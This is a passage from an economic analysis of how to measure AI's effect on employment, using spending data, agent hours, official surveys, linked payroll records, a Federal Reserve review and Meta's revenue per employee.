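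The growth may have had little to do with AI, because adopters were already larger, faster-growing and more likely to have venture capital. They might even have hired more people without AI. ADP's payroll records show a fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs, but this does not contradict the rise in entry-level jobs, because ADP covers a much broader group of employers.

AI spending is more informative when compared with spending on the labour it might replace. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, the study behind amkhal's multiplier, Stevens (2026) followed firms that had used freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT's release. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of these firms' spending that went to the marketplaces fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

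The rise in AI spending was more than five times the fall in freelance spending. At Stevens's estimate of 3 to 30 cents of extra AI spending per dollar cut from freelance spending, replacing freelancers accounts for about 0.5–5% of the firms' AI spending. The rest could have replaced employees, whom these data don't cover, or paid for work that nobody did before. The firms that relied most on freelancers had spent unusually heavily on them in late 2021, so some of the later fall may be a return to normal.

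The type of work matters too. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3%, and Kharazian suggests chatbots may explain the increase. The evidence of substitution would be much stronger than AI bills alone provide if the same firms paid call centres less as their support teams' AI bills rose, while handling as many enquiries.

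### Agent hours and human hours

The ratio of agent hours to human hours measures how much work a firm hands to AI. Anthropic's ratio is six, but if that includes time agents spend waiting for a person, the ratio without waiting time is about 1.2. Comparing firms would require common rules for counting waiting time, several agents working at once, and work that staff later discard.

*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) uses Ramp's data to check indirectly whether agents work without people. If agents ran evenly all week, Sunday would account for 14.3% of businesses' AI use, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). Sunday's share was 9.8% in late 2025 and had fallen to 6.3% by the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use.

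This is reasonable evidence against round-the-clock "software factories" among Ramp's customers, but weak evidence against substitution. An agent that answers customers' questions from Monday to Friday can replace someone who worked the same hours. Many customers also make fewer enquiries at weekends, so even a fully autonomous support agent would be less busy then.

A more direct measure is how employees spend their time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies track this for their researchers, along with headcount and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as compute, instead of labour. Company-wide spending is a poorer measure of automation. Anthropic spent 2.8 times as much on compute and infrastructure as on personnel in the first half of 2026, but much of that compute served customers. If a company's researchers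 moved from writing code to checking agents' code while its research compute grew, AI would probably be doing work they used to do.

### Gaps in official data

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the most current official source on firms' use of AI. It goes to about 200,000 firms every two weeks, and 10–15% reply. In November 2025 the Bureau widened the survey's question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, which would include a restaurant owner using a chatbot to write job advertisements.

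The share of firms reporting AI use rose from 10% to 17% when the survey question was reworded. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that the share had grown by 68%, or about four percentage points, in the year to September 2025. The new wording therefore raised the share by as much as nearly two years of growth at that pace. TechInformed reports that the change was large enough to need a new time series. Joining the old and new series would make it look as if AI had suddenly spread through American business just as coding agents improved.

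Estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9% to 78%, depending on the source and the definition. The Annual Business Survey has a much larger sample than the two-weekly survey, but it doesn't ask about AI every year, and its answers about 2020–2022 came out only in autumn 2024.

The main household survey asks people about their jobs but not about AI, so researchers have to infer AI's effect from how exposed each occupation is to it. The sample is also too small to follow groups such as young programmers.

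A more serious gap is that the government does not routinely link firms' survey answers to hiring and pay records. A manager may report that AI has not changed headcount while payroll records show that the firm has stopped recruiting graduates. Goldschlag also expects managers' assessments to become less reliable over time, because when a firm changes its software, products and organisation together, managers will find it hard to tell which change affected employment.

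### Linked records and new questions

The records needed to close this gap already exist. Employers report each worker's quarterly earnings to their state's unemployment insurance system, and the Census Bureau combines these reports in a national database. Goldschlag and Palagashvili both recommend linking this database with the answers to the AI questions. Researchers could then follow hiring, departures and pay at firms that use AI and at similar firms that don't, as they already can in Denmark.

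Most states' records don't include occupations. Goldschlag suggests taking them from income tax returns or requiring employers to report them, as Washington state has begun to do. Statistics from the database appear about nine months late. Goldschlag proposes adding the national register of new hires, which is faster because employers must report each new hire within 20 days.

Linked records could also help identify outsourcing. Goldschmidt and Schmieder searched for groups of workers who moved together from one employer to another. Repeating their search in American records could show whether workers who left a firm had moved to a contractor, although it would not find work sent abroad.

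Palagashvili also proposes a "likely nonemployer" series. The Census Bureau already estimates which business applications will lead to a payroll by checking what happened to earlier applicants. Linking applications to tax data on nonemployer businesses would let it estimate in a similar way which will lead to a business without employees, instead of treating every application that isn't high-propensity as a solo business. The series would still miss sole proprietors who never apply for a business tax number.

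Other proposals would add questions to existing surveys. Palagashvili wants workers to report which tasks AI affects and whether it has changed their duties or hours. Goldschlag suggests using the monthly survey of job openings to ask employers how many hires and departures were due to AI. This would provide job counts, whereas current surveys record only whether employment rose or fell.

The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in the U.S. Senate, would put some of these ideas into law. It would add questions about AI use to the household survey and the two business surveys, and let AI companies voluntarily share adoption data with statistical agencies. Palagashvili recommends that Congress use the bill to require linking survey answers to employment records.

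The Senate referred the *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* to its health, education, labour and pensions committee on 3 December 2025 (Congress Docket, 2025). The bill was still there when a subcommittee held a hearing on AI and the workforce on 29 July 2026. The same committee has a related bill, the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, on voluntary disclosure of workforce data by companies that develop or use AI (Congress Docket, 2026).

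### The Federal Reserve staff's review

In a review published in July 2026, Soto and colleagues compiled existing public indicators. They sort them into three groups, in the order they expect a major new technology to affect the economy: capabilities and costs, then investment and adoption, then productivity and employment. The first group includes METR's time horizons, and the second includes technology companies' capital spending and the Census survey of AI use. None of the groups includes revenue per employee.

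The review concludes that the evidence fits a "buildout phase" better than the start of widespread displacement. AI capabilities, investment and adoption were rising quickly, while effects on employment remained confined to particular groups. Value added per hour had long grown faster in highly exposed sectors such as information and finance, and the review found no clear change in that pattern.

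The signs of a broader change would be a widening gap between exposed and other sectors, a sustained shift in employment among exposed groups, and evidence that AI investment is raising productivity. The review also tracks layoffs in the information sector, but these would miss much of the early effect if firms mainly respond to AI by hiring fewer people.

Falling prices could hide a productivity gain. In many services, statisticians estimate output from revenue, so if AI halves the price of a legal document and the statistics don't fully adjust for the lower price, output will appear to fall.

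### Reading the measures together

Combining measures can distinguish causes that have similar effects on revenue per employee. The table shows the most likely pattern when each cause acts alone. Output means the quantity of goods or services a firm supplies.

| Cause | Headcount | Revenue per employee | Human hours per unit of output, including contractors' | Payments to contractors | AI spending relative to payroll |
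|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI substitution | Falls, or grows more slowly than sales | Usually rises | Fall | Flat or falling | Rises |
| Outsourcing | Falls | Rises | Flat | Jump | Little change |
| Demand boom | Flat or rising | Rises | Flat, or fall if copies cost little | Rise with sales | Little change |
| Valuation bubble | Often rises | Flat or falling | Flat or rising | Flat or rising | May rise |
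| Correction of over-hiring | Falls after a hiring surge | Returns to trend | Fall once | Little change | Little change |

Valuation per employee can rise in all five cases, so it does little to distinguish them. In a bubble, it rises without a matching improvement in hours or revenue. Several causes can also be present at once. For example, a company that over-hired in 2021 may adopt AI while it cuts staff.

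Meta, the parent company of Facebook, shows how far public accounts go. The figures come from its annual reports.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 117.9 | 116.6 | 134.9 | 164.5 | 201.0 |
| Employees at year-end | 71,970 | 86,482 | 67,317 | 74,067 | 78,865 |
| Revenue per employee ($ million) | 1.64 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 2.22 | 2.55 |

Meta's revenue per employee rose by almost half in 2023, the kind of jump that people now attribute to AI. Part of the rise comes from the timing of the staff count, because the 2022 total still included most of the 11,000 people Meta had laid off that November. Dividing revenue by the average of each year's opening and closing headcounts reduces the rise to 19%.

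The rest of the 2023 rise is consistent with Meta correcting its over-hiring. Its headcount had almost doubled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2022, while its revenue grew by 65%. When its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the 2022 layoffs, he admitted that he had wrongly expected the pandemic's surge in online business to last. The best AI models of 2023 had time horizons of about four minutes, so they probably didn't replace many of the people who left.

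Between 2023 and 2025, headcount grew by 17% and revenue by 49%. These figures fit a demand boom, since showing more advertisements takes few extra staff. AI substitution at a growing company would produce the same figures. AI could also have raised revenue by matching advertisements to users better, without replacing anyone.

Choosing between these explanations would require the data in the last three columns of the table, which Meta's accounts don't include. The accounts don't give the number of contractors or their hours, and they don't separate the AI that Meta's staff use from the AI that runs its products. Under the new accounting rule, Meta's 2027 accounts, due in early 2028, should show much of its payroll cost, but the rule doesn't require Meta to report contractors' hours.
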